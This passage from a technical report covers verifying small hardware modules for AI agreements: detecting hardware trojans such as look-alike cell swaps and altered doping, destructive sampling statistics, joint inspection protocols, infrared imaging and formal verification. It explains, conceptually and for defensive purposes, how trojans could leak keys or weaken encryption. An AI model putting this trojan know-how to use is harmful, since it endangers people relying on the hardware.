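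For the identical pairs, *d* is effectively zero, so the number of altered cells does not matter. Cleaner pictures of the same kind would not help a method that uses only vias. Dorschel and colleagues doubt that a skilled person would do better than the software.

A small chip also makes this method slightly harder to use, because the method needs enough copies of each cell type to average out the noise, and a chip with 50,000 cells may contain only a few of some types. People would have to check the reference patterns for those types by hand, or take the via positions from the factory's design files.

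### What the study leaves out

All these results come from one set of pictures, taken from the back of four chips. Dorschel and colleagues call two cells indistinguishable if they couldn't tell them apart in those pictures, and they accept that other kinds of imaging might show differences between some of them. They didn't test whether electrical measurements would reveal a swap.

They assume an attacker who can only replace one standard cell with another from the same library. This is realistic for a hacker or a dishonest employee with access to the layout files. One person could make the change, and the factory would then manufacture the altered chip by its normal process without noticing. But a state that controls the factory could also change the process, and the researchers say that no practical defence exists against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. Two rival states would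 have to worry about that kind of attacker if either made the chips.

### Changes to the doping

An attacker can also leave every cell and wire in place and alter only the dopants, the impurities in the silicon. Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson described such trojans in 2013. An inspector comparing ordinary pictures of the chip with its layout would find nothing wrong.

Sugawara and colleagues replied in 2014 that electron microscopy can make differences in doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues left the technique out of their study because they expect pictures of uniformly high quality across a whole die to be expensive and difficult to obtain, but they recommend it as an extra check for chips that justify the expense. It might also distinguish some of the cells that look identical in ordinary pictures.

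A small chip helps most when inspection requires dopant-sensitive imaging. If this takes ten times as long as the ordinary imaging in the four-chip test (an illustrative guess), one microscope could cover the transistor layer of a 4 mm² chip in three weeks to three months. It would need 11 to 46 years for an accelerator the size of Nvidia's H100.

The simplest doping trojans and cell swaps are easier to notice because they act all the time. Trippel and colleagues argue that doping trojans barely change a chip's power use, but are crude and hard to control, so ordinary testing after manufacture can expose them. In 2019 they knew of no trojan made by replacing or removing circuits that was both stealthy and controllable. The Ibex example doesn't overturn that judgement, since anyone who tries a forbidden operation will notice that it succeeds. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with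 a trigger would need many more replaced cells, and each extra cell gives inspectors another chance to find the trojan unless it is also a look-alike.

How much testing helps depends on what the altered circuit does. If a module computes hashes, one reversed signal in the hashing circuit would probably make almost every hash wrong, and comparing the results with those from any ordinary computer would reveal the fault. A weakened random-number generator is harder to catch because its output still looks random. A security check that always passes is also harder to catch, because honest users never try what it is meant to forbid. Testing also offers little protection against a trojan that is triggered only by a very rare event.

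### What the designer of a small chip can do

The defence with the least overhead is to leave the look-alike cells out of the design. Most logic can be built in several ways, so the design software can work around the missing types. Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28 nm version of Ibex by forbidding the nine types that make up the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, and the timing and power overheads were also below 0.05%. An attacker could still take a forbidden cell from the factory's library, but the chip would no longer contain an identical-looking cell for it to replace.

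This closes the worst gap, but others remain. The next five pairs at 28 nm all score 0.99, and some differ by a single via, so telling them apart depends on clean pictures. A cautious designer could forbid more types at a higher cost, which the researchers did not measure. They would also like factories to offer libraries in which every type has a unique via pattern.

Another defence is to fill the empty space on the chip, leaving nowhere to put extra circuits. The filler has to be tamper-evident, so that the designer can tell if somebody removed it. Filling the whole chip leaves too little room for the wires, so recent methods concentrate on the area around the most sensitive circuits. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts of a processor and two specialised accelerators. Some defences were ineffective, and the better ones still left between tens and thousands of ways to insert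 a known trojan. They concluded that designers should also crowd the space around sensitive wires, because an attacker has to connect the new circuits to such wires.

For a chip that inspectors will photograph, filling seems less urgent than removing look-alikes. The blue team in the four-chip test found all 16 of the added cells, even at 28 nm, so inspection already detects added circuits best. Filling also doesn't prevent swapped cells or altered doping. It mainly helps by making attacks harder on chips that inspectors never open.

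A coarser node gives clearer pictures and, on this evidence, fewer look-alike cells. It isn't enough by itself, because the 90 and 40 nm libraries each contain a pair of identical-looking cells. Designers would do better to measure the candidate libraries than to assume the oldest is the safest. Each library needs measuring only once, and designers don't need to take a chip apart if the factory shares the via positions.

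Finally, inspectors can image the chip from both sides. Imaging from the front exposes the metal layers, including any rerouted wires. Inspectors can also use the lowest metal layer to tell apart some look-alike cells, such as an inverter and a NOR gate at 40 nm. It helps little with the identical XOR and XNOR cells at 90 nm, whose contacts are in the same places. Front-side work is also more expensive. The operator has to remove several different materials cleanly, and the software has to compare irregular metal shapes instead of dots, which is still a research problem.

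### Why no single technique is enough

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways of checking chips from design to manufacture and concluded that none is sufficient protection by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* summarises their reasons, assuming a "high-capability adversary". The attacks include malicious blocks bought from other firms, trojans in the doping, and replacing a whole die inside the package. An update cannot repair any of these once the chip is in service.

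Each attack calls for a different check. If a supplier hid the trojan in a ready-made block, the finished chip will match its layout, so even flawless images won't reveal the trojan, and someone has to find it in the design itself. Dopant-sensitive imaging could expose altered doping, but neither it nor a design review would detect a different die that someone put into the package after the inspectors had chosen their samples.

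Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. They suggest that neutral third parties could carry out the verification, using methods that let manufacturers share data without revealing their secrets. A verification module would be a strong candidate for the strictest checks, since its small die makes even the slowest kinds of imaging practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites their survey as a reason to avoid the problem, and proposes a design that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

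## How many chips must be destroyed to trust the rest?

Fully inspecting a chip destroys it, so the parties have to destroy some of the modules and infer from them what the others contain. The number they must destroy depends mostly on how many chips the attacker altered and whether inspectors can recognise the alteration.

### The chance of catching an altered chip

Suppose an attacker has altered a share *f* of a large batch, and inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *d*. (Here *d* refers to a whole chip, whereas in the last section it referred to one cell.) A chip drawn at random exposes the attack with probability *fd* and fails to expose it with probability 1 − *fd*. If inspectors destroy *n* chips and the results are independent, their chance of catching at least one altered chip is

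1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *fd*. The exact numbers are:

| Share altered (*f*) | Chance of recognising an altered chip (*d*) | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 29 |
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 332 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 2,995 |

The 95% is the chance of catching an attacker who altered that share of the chips. An attacker who altered fewer is more likely to go undetected, so finding no alterations doesn't mean the batch is 95% likely to be clean.

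The formula no longer holds when the sample is a large part of the batch. If one chip in a batch of 1,000 is altered and inspectors always recognise it, destroying *n* chips gives them an *n* ÷ 1,000 chance of catching it. They would have to destroy 950 chips to reach 95%, leaving 50 to use.

The number of modules that must be destroyed depends on who is cheating. If 10,000 modules guard a large group of data centres, a prover that wants to hide a big training run might need to corrupt 1,000 of them, and destroying a random sample of 29 would probably expose it. A verifier that wants to steal model weights may need only one corrupt module in the right place, and the prover would have to destroy 9,500 to have a similar chance of catching it. The prover would do better to make sure that no module can send secrets out of the building.

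Smaller samples can still deter attackers. Destroying 50 chips gives a 40% chance of catching an attacker who altered 1% of them, which is enough if the attacker would lose more than two and a half times the expected gain by getting caught. Flashbots considers deterrence alone too weak for its purpose, which is to convince a stranger that a particular chip is sound.

Baker and colleagues list random sampling as one way to check hardware from suppliers the verifier doesn't trust. Inspectors would compare each sampled chip's silicon with the declared layout, compare that layout with the declared netlist, and look for added analog circuits. Baker and colleagues mark every step as technically challenging, and suggest overseeing manufacturing instead or as well.

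Working on several copies in parallel uses up more chips, which is a serious drawback when altered chips are rare. If inspectors examine only one of 15 layers on each copy, they will see an alteration confined to one layer only if they strip an altered chip to that layer. That cuts *d*, the chance of spotting the alteration in an altered chip, to about 1/15. Catching an alteration present in 1% of chips then takes about 4,500 chips instead of 299.

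### When more samples do not help

An attacker who changes the masks can alter every chip made from them. In that case *f* is 1, and destroying one chip is enough if inspectors can see the change.

Destroying more chips is useless if the inspectors can't see the alteration. The formula is misleading in this case because it treats each inspection as an independent attempt. With *f* at 1 and *d* at only 0.1, it gives a 95% chance of detection after 29 chips. But every chip has the same alteration in the same place, and the inspectors photograph it in the same way. If the attacker used one of the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues identified, the three-hundredth chip will look as normal as the first.

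One way to allow for alterations that the inspection method can't detect is to estimate the probability *v* that it can reveal the rival's alteration at all. The chance of detection can never exceed *v*, however many chips are destroyed. If a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the alteration is invisible to its method, destroying more chips in the same way can't raise the chance of detection above 70%. It should use the next chip for a different kind of test, such as dopant-sensitive imaging.

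Making chips small lets an attacker alter a smaller fraction of them. Factories usually project the mask pattern onto the wafer in rectangles of up to about 26 by 33 mm. An accelerator the size of Nvidia's H100 nearly fills one rectangle, but about 200 copies of a 4 mm² module would fit, and an attacker could alter just one of them. Then *f* is 0.5%, and random sampling requires destroying 598 chips. If inspectors know which position on the mask each chip came from, they can instead destroy one chip from each position, or about 200 in all. They would have to watch the factory cut up the wafers, because the factory's labels could be false.

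### Who picks the sample, and when

If the manufacturer chooses the chips for inspection, it will choose good ones. If the inspecting state chooses, the other side may suspect that it has planted a bad one. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on Flashbots's forum, sketches a procedure in which chance decides:

1. The manufacturer registers every chip in the batch publicly.
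2. A public source of random numbers selects the chips to destroy. Whistleblowers may put down a deposit to nominate others.
3. The inspectors publish their results.
4. A second random draw assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

The second draw stops a manufacturer from directing a single altered chip to a chosen customer. Under a treaty, this draw would assign modules to data centres and to positions inside them.

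Two states could select the chips at random without an outside source of random numbers. Each would publish a commitment to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them to make the selection. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one state chose its number at random. The states would have to agree beforehand that refusing to reveal a number counts as a violation, because otherwise the state that reveals second could back out of a draw it disliked.

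The chips to be destroyed should be drawn as late as possible. Drawing them at the data centre rather than at the factory gate means the check also covers packaging and delivery. Flashbots suggests repeating the checks every few months on a random sample of chips already in service, which could also reveal later tampering.

Inspectors may be lazy or corrupt too. The workshop notes suggest mixing in some deliberately altered chips, with a commitment made beforehand that proves afterwards which ones they were. An inspector who misses them loses credibility. But the manufacturer has to make the altered chips, which gives it an excuse to practise altering them.

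### Keeping the rest from being swapped

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes the risk that a chip will be swapped after inspection as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Non-destructive laboratory methods carry this risk too, because a chip sent to a distant X-ray machine could be swapped on the way back. The upfront cost of making a modified chip can be trivial for a state. Huang, a hardware designer known as "bunnie", estimated in a 2024 conference talk, *IRIS*, that an attacker could produce a modified network chip on an older process for less than $300,000 up front.

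Ordinary seals offer little protection. Huang notes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on his blog bunniestudios, that most tamper-evident tape is sold by the roll on grey markets, and that parcel tracking is too infrequent to rule out a diversion. Seals with a random pattern, such as glitter set in glue, are much harder to copy, but few people use them and there are no standard tools for checking them.

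A secret key inside each chip gives stronger protection against substitution. The chip proves its identity by signing a fresh challenge, so a substitute would need the original's key to pass. Flashbots rejects the common practice of loading the key from outside, because whoever loads it can keep a copy. It proposes that the chip generate its own key, ideally only when the chip reaches the verifier or the operator.

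An attacker might still extract the key in a laboratory. Some of these attacks take hours and probably destroy the chip, so Flashbots proposes sending each chip a random challenge every few minutes or hours and treating missed answers as suspicious. This does not catch attacks that leave the chip running, or a swap that happens before anyone has registered the key. Until the key is registered, the two states would need to guard the chips jointly, either by having people from both sides stay with them or by keeping them in a store that neither side can open alone.

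### Agreeing on a result once the chip is gone

Suppose one state's inspectors announce they have found a trojan, and the other state says the pictures are fake. Nobody can inspect the chip again. The pictures don't show which chip they came from, and a half-dissolved chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity. The workshop notes list this among the unsolved problems, along with the opposite case, in which an inspector sees a trojan and doesn't report it.

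If inspectors report an alteration and others dispute it, a second team can destroy another chip and look in the same place. This easily settles the dispute when every chip has the alteration. But if only 1% of chips have it, the second team has a 99% chance of drawing a clean chip, which would leave the dispute unsettled. Inspectors who find a rare trojan may therefore have to convince everyone using only the chip they found it in.

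For this reason, the parties should inspect the chips together from the start. The workshop notes suggest doing the analysis in public, as in some vote recounts. Two states could confirm a chip's identity together before opening it, keep it in joint custody, and commit to each image as the microscope produces it. Flashbots also mentions microscopes that sign their own images, although the parties would then have to trust the microscopes. If each state instead destroyed its own share of the sample at home, laboratory secrets would be protected, but neither state would have much reason to believe the other if it reported a problem.

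### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang's infrared inspection doesn't destroy the chip and can be done where the chip is used. Silicon becomes transparent to light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can just detect. After removing the camera's infrared filter, a person can shine infrared light through the bare back of a chip on a finished circuit board and photograph the reflection from the lowest metal layers.

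The long wavelength limits the detail. Huang's 2023 pictures had pixels 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres wide, while a logic gate made at 28 nm is about 0.8 micrometres tall. By 2024 he had an automated machine that scanned a square millimetre in seconds. It had a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip, and at 22 nm it could rule out more than a couple of dozen unexplained extra storage elements.

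| Alteration | What an infrared picture can show |
|---|---|
| A different chip, or an extra functional block | Clearly visible |
| 10 to 100 added cells | Probably visible |
| A cell replaced by another type | Unreliable, since most gates appear as fuzzy blobs |
| Rerouted wires in the middle metal layers | Nothing |
| Altered doping | Nothing |

The fourth row shows a serious gap. Huang's example is a chip that encrypts with AES-256, which passes data through the same circuit in 14 rounds. By tying a few control signals together, perhaps just by changing vias, an attacker could make only two of those rounds take effect. The chip would still decrypt its own messages correctly, take the usual time and draw roughly the usual power. If the key never leaves the chip, the user would have to analyse the encrypted output to discover the weakness.

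Huang wants to combine infrared images with scan chains, which are test circuits that link a chip's registers so that a tester can load bit patterns and read the results. A trojan could detect the test and supply the right answers, but that would take extra gates. The test has to be hard enough that faking it would take more gates than could go unnoticed in the images. In 2024 Huang had no formal proof of how many gates could go unnoticed. Flashbots adds that scan chains can make it easier for someone with physical access to extract secrets.

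### Chips made to be inspected

Later work has made infrared inspection cheaper and more available, but its basic limits remain. *Open-IRIS*, an MIT undergraduate thesis (Becker, 2025), describes an open-source machine built for under $1,000, though its optical resolution was 3.47 micrometres at best.

Huang has also helped produce a chip for this kind of inspection, a 22 nm microcontroller called the Baochip-1x. The package leaves the chip's polished back exposed, according to Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 Introducing Baochip-1x Support*, but Huang says in the same piece that users still can't check every wire and connection. The first boards for buyers left the factory on 26 June 2026, he reported in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026).

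In May 2026 Huang examined whether someone could hide memory in the chip. *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) concludes that even a home-made infrared microscope would reveal an extra memory block. This rules out a few hidden kilobytes but not a few dozen bytes, which are enough to hold a copy of a cryptographic key. Huang calls detection "a coin toss" against an attacker who can customise memory inside the factory, though he thinks detection is probable at 22 nm.

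The Baochip is a useful demonstration but a poor model for a treaty module. Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x* explains that the chip shares its masks with another company's product, whose circuits are still present but disabled. Inspectors would have to confirm that those circuits stay off. The published design also omits some parts.

Infrared inspection also requires the back of the chip to be bare, which rules out protective coatings and meshes there. If somebody adds such protection after the inspection, the next inspector can check only that the protection is intact. Heavily doped silicon is also a problem because it scatters the light too much, according to Huang's slides, which list Intel and, with a question mark, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC as possible examples.

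### Modules and accelerators compared

A hundred Baochip boards cost $899, so destroying 299 would cost about $2,700. A treaty module made in small numbers would cost more, but even at an illustrative $100 each, destroying 299 would cost about $30,000. Destroying 299 accelerators at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost about $9 million. A state could afford that, and the sample would be only 3% of a batch of 10,000.

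Verification modules and accelerators differ much more in the laboratory time they need. The four-chip test gives a rough estimate of two to ten weeks per module, so a sample of 299 would take 30 microscopes five months to two years. The same number of H100-sized accelerators would take more than 15,000 microscope-years at the 28 nm chip's rate. Faster scanning would shorten both times, but the accelerators would still need hundreds of times as much work.

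Inspectors could then use infrared imaging to check the remaining modules. At five minutes each, one machine would photograph 9,700 of them in about five weeks. Inspectors could also photograph each sampled chip in infrared before destroying it, to get reference pictures of chips whose contents they had checked. A trojan could still go undetected if it was too small for infrared and present in too few chips for the sample to catch. Infrared inspection would be impossible on any accelerator that received its power through metal on the back of the chip, which Huang says would interfere with the imaging.

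## What can formal verification prove about a small chip's design?

Inspecting the silicon can't expose a trojan a designer hid in the RTL. Reviewers can read the RTL and simulate it, but a simulation covers only the cases someone tries. Suppose a designer adds logic that copies the raw input to the output whenever the first 64 bits of the input match a secret pattern. Random tests would trigger it about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

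Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that the design has a stated property for every input and in every state it can reach. It works best on small, simple designs.

### Stating the property

Take a block that may output only the hash of its input. It stores a message *M*, works through the 64 rounds of a hash function *H*, then raises a signal called *ready* and puts the result on its output wires. An obvious property to require is:

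*In every clock cycle, if ready is 1, the output equals H(M), and if ready is 0, the output is all zeros.*

Engineers write such statements as assertions, usually in the same language as the RTL. This one rules out the copying trojan, but it doesn't rule out every leak. A designer could make *ready* rise one cycle late whenever the first bit of *M* is 1. Every hash would still be correct, but anyone watching the wires would learn a bit of the message. A second property rules that out too:

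*Someone who knows only H(M) and when the block started can predict every output wire in every cycle.*

A proof that the chip's design gives the right answer doesn't establish that it reveals nothing beyond that answer.

### Proving it for every state

A block's state is the contents of all its storage, so a block with *n* bits of storage has 2ⁿ possible states. With 200 bits, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a computer checking a billion billion states a second would need about 5 × 10³⁴ years to check them all. A circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 typically stores more than 700 bits.

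Model checkers turn the RTL into a logical formula in which the stored bits and inputs are unknowns. A program called a solver then searches for values that break the property, without listing the states. It can easily find the copying trojan, because the formula contains the trojan's secret pattern. If the solver proves that no values break the property, the proof covers every combination of stored bits and inputs.

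The simplest version, bounded model checking, checks the design's behaviour for a fixed number of clock cycles after a reset. It is good at finding bugs, but a check of 100 cycles would miss a trojan that counts to 2⁴⁰ before acting. At 100 MHz, that trojan would act after about three hours.

Induction covers every cycle in two steps:

1. Show that the property holds at reset.
2. Show that if it holds in any one cycle, it also holds in the next.

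On the hash block, the second step fails at first. The solver finds a state in which 63 rounds are complete but the working register contains garbage, and one cycle later the garbage appears on the output with *ready* at 1. The real block can never reach that state, but the property does not exclude it. The engineer therefore adds an invariant, a further statement that always holds: after every round, the working register matches a reference version of the hash running beside the circuit. The solver then only has to show that one round of the circuit does the same as one round of the reference. A common variant, *k*-induction, assumes the property for *k* cycles in a row, which excludes some of the impossible starting states without extra invariants.

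Finding the invariants is the hard part. Pipelines, interrupts and memory that responds late add ways for one part of the chip to affect another, and each needs its own invariants. They also make the formulas larger, and multiplication is hard for solvers even in small circuits. The effort therefore depends more on how the parts interact than on the number of transistors, and there is no particular size at which proof becomes impossible.

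Engineers also use a related technique called equivalence checking, which compares two descriptions of the same circuit, such as the RTL and the netlist, and proves that they always behave alike. It usually pairs up the storage elements in the two descriptions and compares only the logic between them, so it can handle much larger designs.

Information-flow tracking labels secret data and follows the label through the logic. In the hash block, *M* carries the label and only the finished hash may lose it, so a label on *ready* would expose the timing leak. Labels can also spread to signals that reveal nothing, and people have to sort out these false alarms. In *Verification of a Practical Hardware Security Architecture Through Static Information Flow Analysis*, Ferraiuolo, Xu and colleagues (2017) built the labels into a hardware description language, so that software can check the flows without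 simulating the chip.

### Proofs about a small processor

Ibex, the open-source core inside OpenTitan, is one of the best-verified designs a module could borrow. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) covers both the ordinary core and an extended version from Microsoft in which every pointer carries limits on the memory it may access. It compares each with a specification in Sail, a language for defining exactly what a processor's instructions do. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, uses a Sail model as its official reference.

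They proved that the core, started in the same state as the specification, makes the same sequence of memory reads and writes forever. They first proved each type of instruction correct separately, then proved that nothing changes the processor's state between instructions. They also had to prove that the core always reaches another point of comparison with the specification, because a core that stopped reaching them could depart from the specification undetected.

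The work exposed around 30 bugs in Microsoft's version, four of which let a program widen its own access to memory. In one of those four, the core correctly rejected an illegal instruction but still sent its memory request. If the memory's response arrived just as another instruction was finishing, the hardware merged two addresses and changed the pointer's limits. Ordinary tests could easily miss that coincidence. Ploix and colleagues accept, however, that intensive simulation would have caught some of the 30 bugs, since the design was still immature. Ordinary Ibex, which had already been tested extensively, had two bugs. One was more or less harmless. In the other, the core checked one instruction against outdated memory-protection settings, which the team did not consider a significant vulnerability.

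Even this core was hard to verify. It has a short pipeline, no cache and no branch prediction, yet the team found almost all the invariants manually by studying failed proofs, and did not attempt conclusive proofs for multiplication and division. Ploix and colleagues note that earlier work at Arm on much more complex processors produced only bounded proofs.

### Proofs about a whole device

A module contains firmware and input-output circuits as well as a processor, so a proof about the processor alone doesn't cover the whole module. The closest work to a whole-module proof is on hardware security modules, which are small devices that hold a secret key and do one job with it. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a framework that relates the signals on a device's wires directly to a short specification.

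Their definition of security compares two worlds. In the real world, an attacker can set the device's input wires and read its output wires in every cycle. In the ideal world, the attacker interacts with an emulator that must imitate the device using only queries to the specification. If the attacker can't tell the two worlds apart, they learn nothing from the wires beyond what the specification allows. This definition applies the stricter of the hash block's two properties to a whole device.

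Knox could not handle public-key cryptography, because the optimised code differed too much from the mathematical definition for a solver to relate the two. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, Parfait, that can. Parfait describes the system at five levels, from the specification through source code, C and assembly language to the circuit, and a theorem combines the proofs between neighbouring levels into one. At the lowest step, Parfait repeatedly compares the processor with the assembly program as both run. When two values match, it replaces both with the same new unknown, which keeps the formulas from growing over tens of millions of cycles.

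The team verified two devices on two processors. One device signs certificates. The other returns a keyed hash of a password, so it closely resembles the hash block.

| Device | Processor | Specification | Software | Hardware | Time to check the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password hasher | PicoRV32 | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 3,000 lines | 8 minutes |
| Password hasher | Ibex | 30 lines | 1,000 lines | 13,500 lines | 6 minutes |
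| Certificate signer | PicoRV32 | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 3,000 lines | 100 hours |
| Certificate signer | Ibex | 40 lines | 2,300 lines | 13,500 lines | 80 hours |

The smaller processor took longer to check because it needs more clock cycles to run the same program. The computation the device has to perform affected the checking time far more here than the size of the hardware did.

Reusing the proofs took little work. Moving from Ibex to PicoRV32 took two hours and ten new lines of proof, and writing and verifying the password hasher also took two hours once the tools existed. Athalye and colleagues could not separate the work on the first device from the work of building the tools, so these figures are a poor guide to how much work starting from scratch would take.

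The proof uses a slightly modified Ibex, with no asynchronous resets and a different multiplier. The devices are also slow. The signer produces 1.1 signatures a second on Ibex, compared with 8.1 when built with an ordinary compiler and about 13 for two commercial products, mainly because the verified compiler generates slower code. That would be fast enough to sign an hourly report, but some of the duties proposed for a module need much more speed.

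### What researchers have checked in OpenTitan

OpenTitan surrounds its Ibex core with encryption circuits and several kinds of memory, and researchers have examined the chip in pieces. Meza, Restuccia and colleagues (2023), in *Security Verification of the OpenTitan Hardware Root of Trust*, applied information-flow tracking to the controller of the chip's one-time programmable memory, which holds data for starting the chip securely and proving its identity. They found that an encryption circuit was sending unfinished results to its outputs, where other parts of the chip might read them. The OpenTitan team issued a patch, according to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025). Kastner Research Group's *Putting a Name to a Face* explains that the mistake was common enough to be added to the standard public catalogue of hardware weaknesses in April 2025.

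This was not a proof. The researchers tracked the labels in simulation, so their result covers only the runs they simulated.

A search for bugs also has no clear stopping point. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search firmware and RTL from OpenTitan and two other open security projects, Caliptra and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, more than half of them in one part of Caliptra's firmware. When the team ran the same scan five times, 16 of the 25 issues they could match by location appeared in only one run, so a sixth run would probably have found more.

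A proof settles the property it covers, but someone has to think of that property first. In one earlier Caliptra bug, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was allowed to issue them. The bug caused no crash or memory corruption, so a proof would have caught it only if someone had written down which callers could issue which commands.

### Proofs written by AI

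Writing invariants and proof scripts has been the laborious part of formal verification, and in 2026 AI systems began to take over much of that work. In *CIll* (2026), a language model reads the RTL of RISC-V processors and proposes helper invariants. A model checker then tests each one, so a wrong invariant wastes time but can't make a false property pass.

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports a more ambitious proof. Out-of-order processors rearrange instructions to save time, and Parfait's developers had said that handling them would take new ideas. AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and found a mistake in a specification. However, the team built the hardware and the proof together, which is easier than verifying a finished commercial chip. The theorem also covers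 only what programs can observe, whereas Parfait's covers every signal on the wires.

Results on software are similar. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent proved all 318 lemmas in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a compiler proof in which people gave guidance but wrote none of the formal proof.

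Two rival states could accept a proof from an AI system that neither trusts, because a separate program checks every step. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) finds the same division of labour across the field, where language models make proposals and solvers and model checkers establish whether they are correct.

In the multiprocessor project, an agent's first specification rule for one kind of memory write was stricter than the hardware, and the agent then rewrote it. That may well have been the right correction, and the team had to approve changes to the agreed specifications. But someone could also get a trojan through a proof by loosening the specification until a bad design satisfies it, so both states would need to read every change.

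### From specification to silicon

A proof about RTL says nothing about the finished chip unless every later step preserves what was proved.

| Link | What checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to specification | People from both states read it | The specification permits something harmful |
| Specification to RTL | Model checking, induction and proof assistants | The trojan is in a part that the proof leaves out |
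| RTL to netlist | Equivalence checking | Engineers add test circuits later and nobody repeats the check |
| Netlist to layout | Software extracts the circuit from the drawing and compares the two | The drawing contains analogue effects that the netlist doesn't describe |
| Layout to silicon | Inspectors delayer and photograph sampled chips | Look-alike cells, altered doping, or a trojan in chips outside the sample |

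Chip companies routinely carry out the two middle checks on their own files to catch honest mistakes. An inspector who distrusts the designer starts instead with pictures of the silicon and a claim about the source code. The inspector must check whether the scanned layout matches a description of the hardware in a design language. Baker and colleagues call this problem hardware design attestation and list it among the open research problems for verifying AI agreements. Little work exists on it because a customer who trusts the designer doesn't need it.

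One way to check a chip against its design is to recover a netlist from pictures of the chip and prove it equivalent to the RTL. Design software rearranges logic and discards names, though, so the inspector may not know which storage element in the silicon corresponds to which line of code. Equivalence checking needs that pairing to run quickly. An error in reading the pictures, such as mistaking an XNOR gate for the similar-looking XOR gate, also means that the proof is about a circuit that isn't on the chip.

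The alternative is to work downwards from the RTL, running the design software on it again and comparing the resulting layout with the scan. Baker and colleagues point out that this software doesn't always give the same result twice and that processing a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Both problems should be milder for a small module, because its designers could choose settings that give repeatable results and the job would need far fewer computers. The designers could also give the inspector the list that pairs storage elements with code. The inspector wouldn't have to trust the list, because a false pairing should make the equivalence check fail.

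Publishing the RTL isn't always enough for either method. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* treats the encoding of the chip's manufacturing stage as a "netlist secret", so anyone matching the silicon to the public code would need to know the encoding or work around it. According to documentation in Open Se Cura's code repository, the one-time programmable memory also depends on a proprietary block behind the open controller. A treaty module would be better without either a secret encoding or a proprietary block.

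Firmware needs a separate check. If it is in read-only memory built into the chip's layout, inspectors can recover it from the pictures. The proof can then cover the firmware too, as Parfait's proofs do for its devices. Firmware in rewritable memory can change after the inspection.

### What a proof leaves open

Behaviour outside the specification is the most serious gap when the designer is the suspect. The Ibex proof assumes that nobody enters debug mode, partly because the specification doesn't describe it, so a trojan in the debug circuits would not make the proof fail. It also assumes that memory answers within ten cycles, which an attacker who controls the memory could violate. Designers can leave features such as debug mode out of the chip, or prove a property like Parfait's that covers every output wire, so that unexplained behaviour makes the proof fail. They can also measure how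 much of a circuit their assertions cover, as *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) did for 108 assertions on 35 OpenTitan blocks.

A specification can also be too permissive. The kind of digital signature that Parfait's signer produces contains a number that should look random. If the specification required only a valid signature, a trojan could choose these numbers to leak the key a few bits at a time. Parfait's specification fixes how the device computes the number, so a trojan could not choose it without violating the specification. The specification is also only 40 lines long, short enough for both states to debate every word.

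A proof that considers only a chip's results can't rule out timing leaks. After describing their own proof, Ploix and colleagues mention that another group found an attacker could, in principle, learn a little about arbitrary words in memory by timing Microsoft's version of Ibex. The remedy is to prove timing cycle by cycle, as Knox and Parfait do. Parfait's signer, for instance, always computes a full signature and blanks it afterwards if something was wrong, so an error takes as long as a success.

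Power use, heat and radio emissions don't appear in RTL, and Parfait's proofs exclude them. Leaks through these channels matter more for a treaty module than for a server in a locked room, because the prover has the module in its own building and could measure them. To counter this, designers add circuits that disguise the power use, take laboratory measurements, and limit who can get near the device.

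An attacker with physical access can also disturb the voltage to make a circuit misbehave, which breaks the proof's assumption that gates work. OpenTitan's firmware checks important values twice and represents true and false by two numbers that differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit can't turn one into the other. *SYNFI* (2022) presents a way to analyse the chip's defences against such faults before manufacture.

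Analogue blocks, such as random-number sources and voltage sensors, can't be fully modelled as digital logic, so a proof of the design depends on the assumption that they work correctly. The usual response is to use few of them, surround each with a verified digital circuit and test them separately. Zhao (2024) extended Knox's definition of security to devices that use random numbers in an MIT thesis, but no proof about the digital logic can show that the physical source is unpredictable. A module that only computes hashes could work without a random-number source, but if it had to sign the hashes, it would still need a secure way to get a key.

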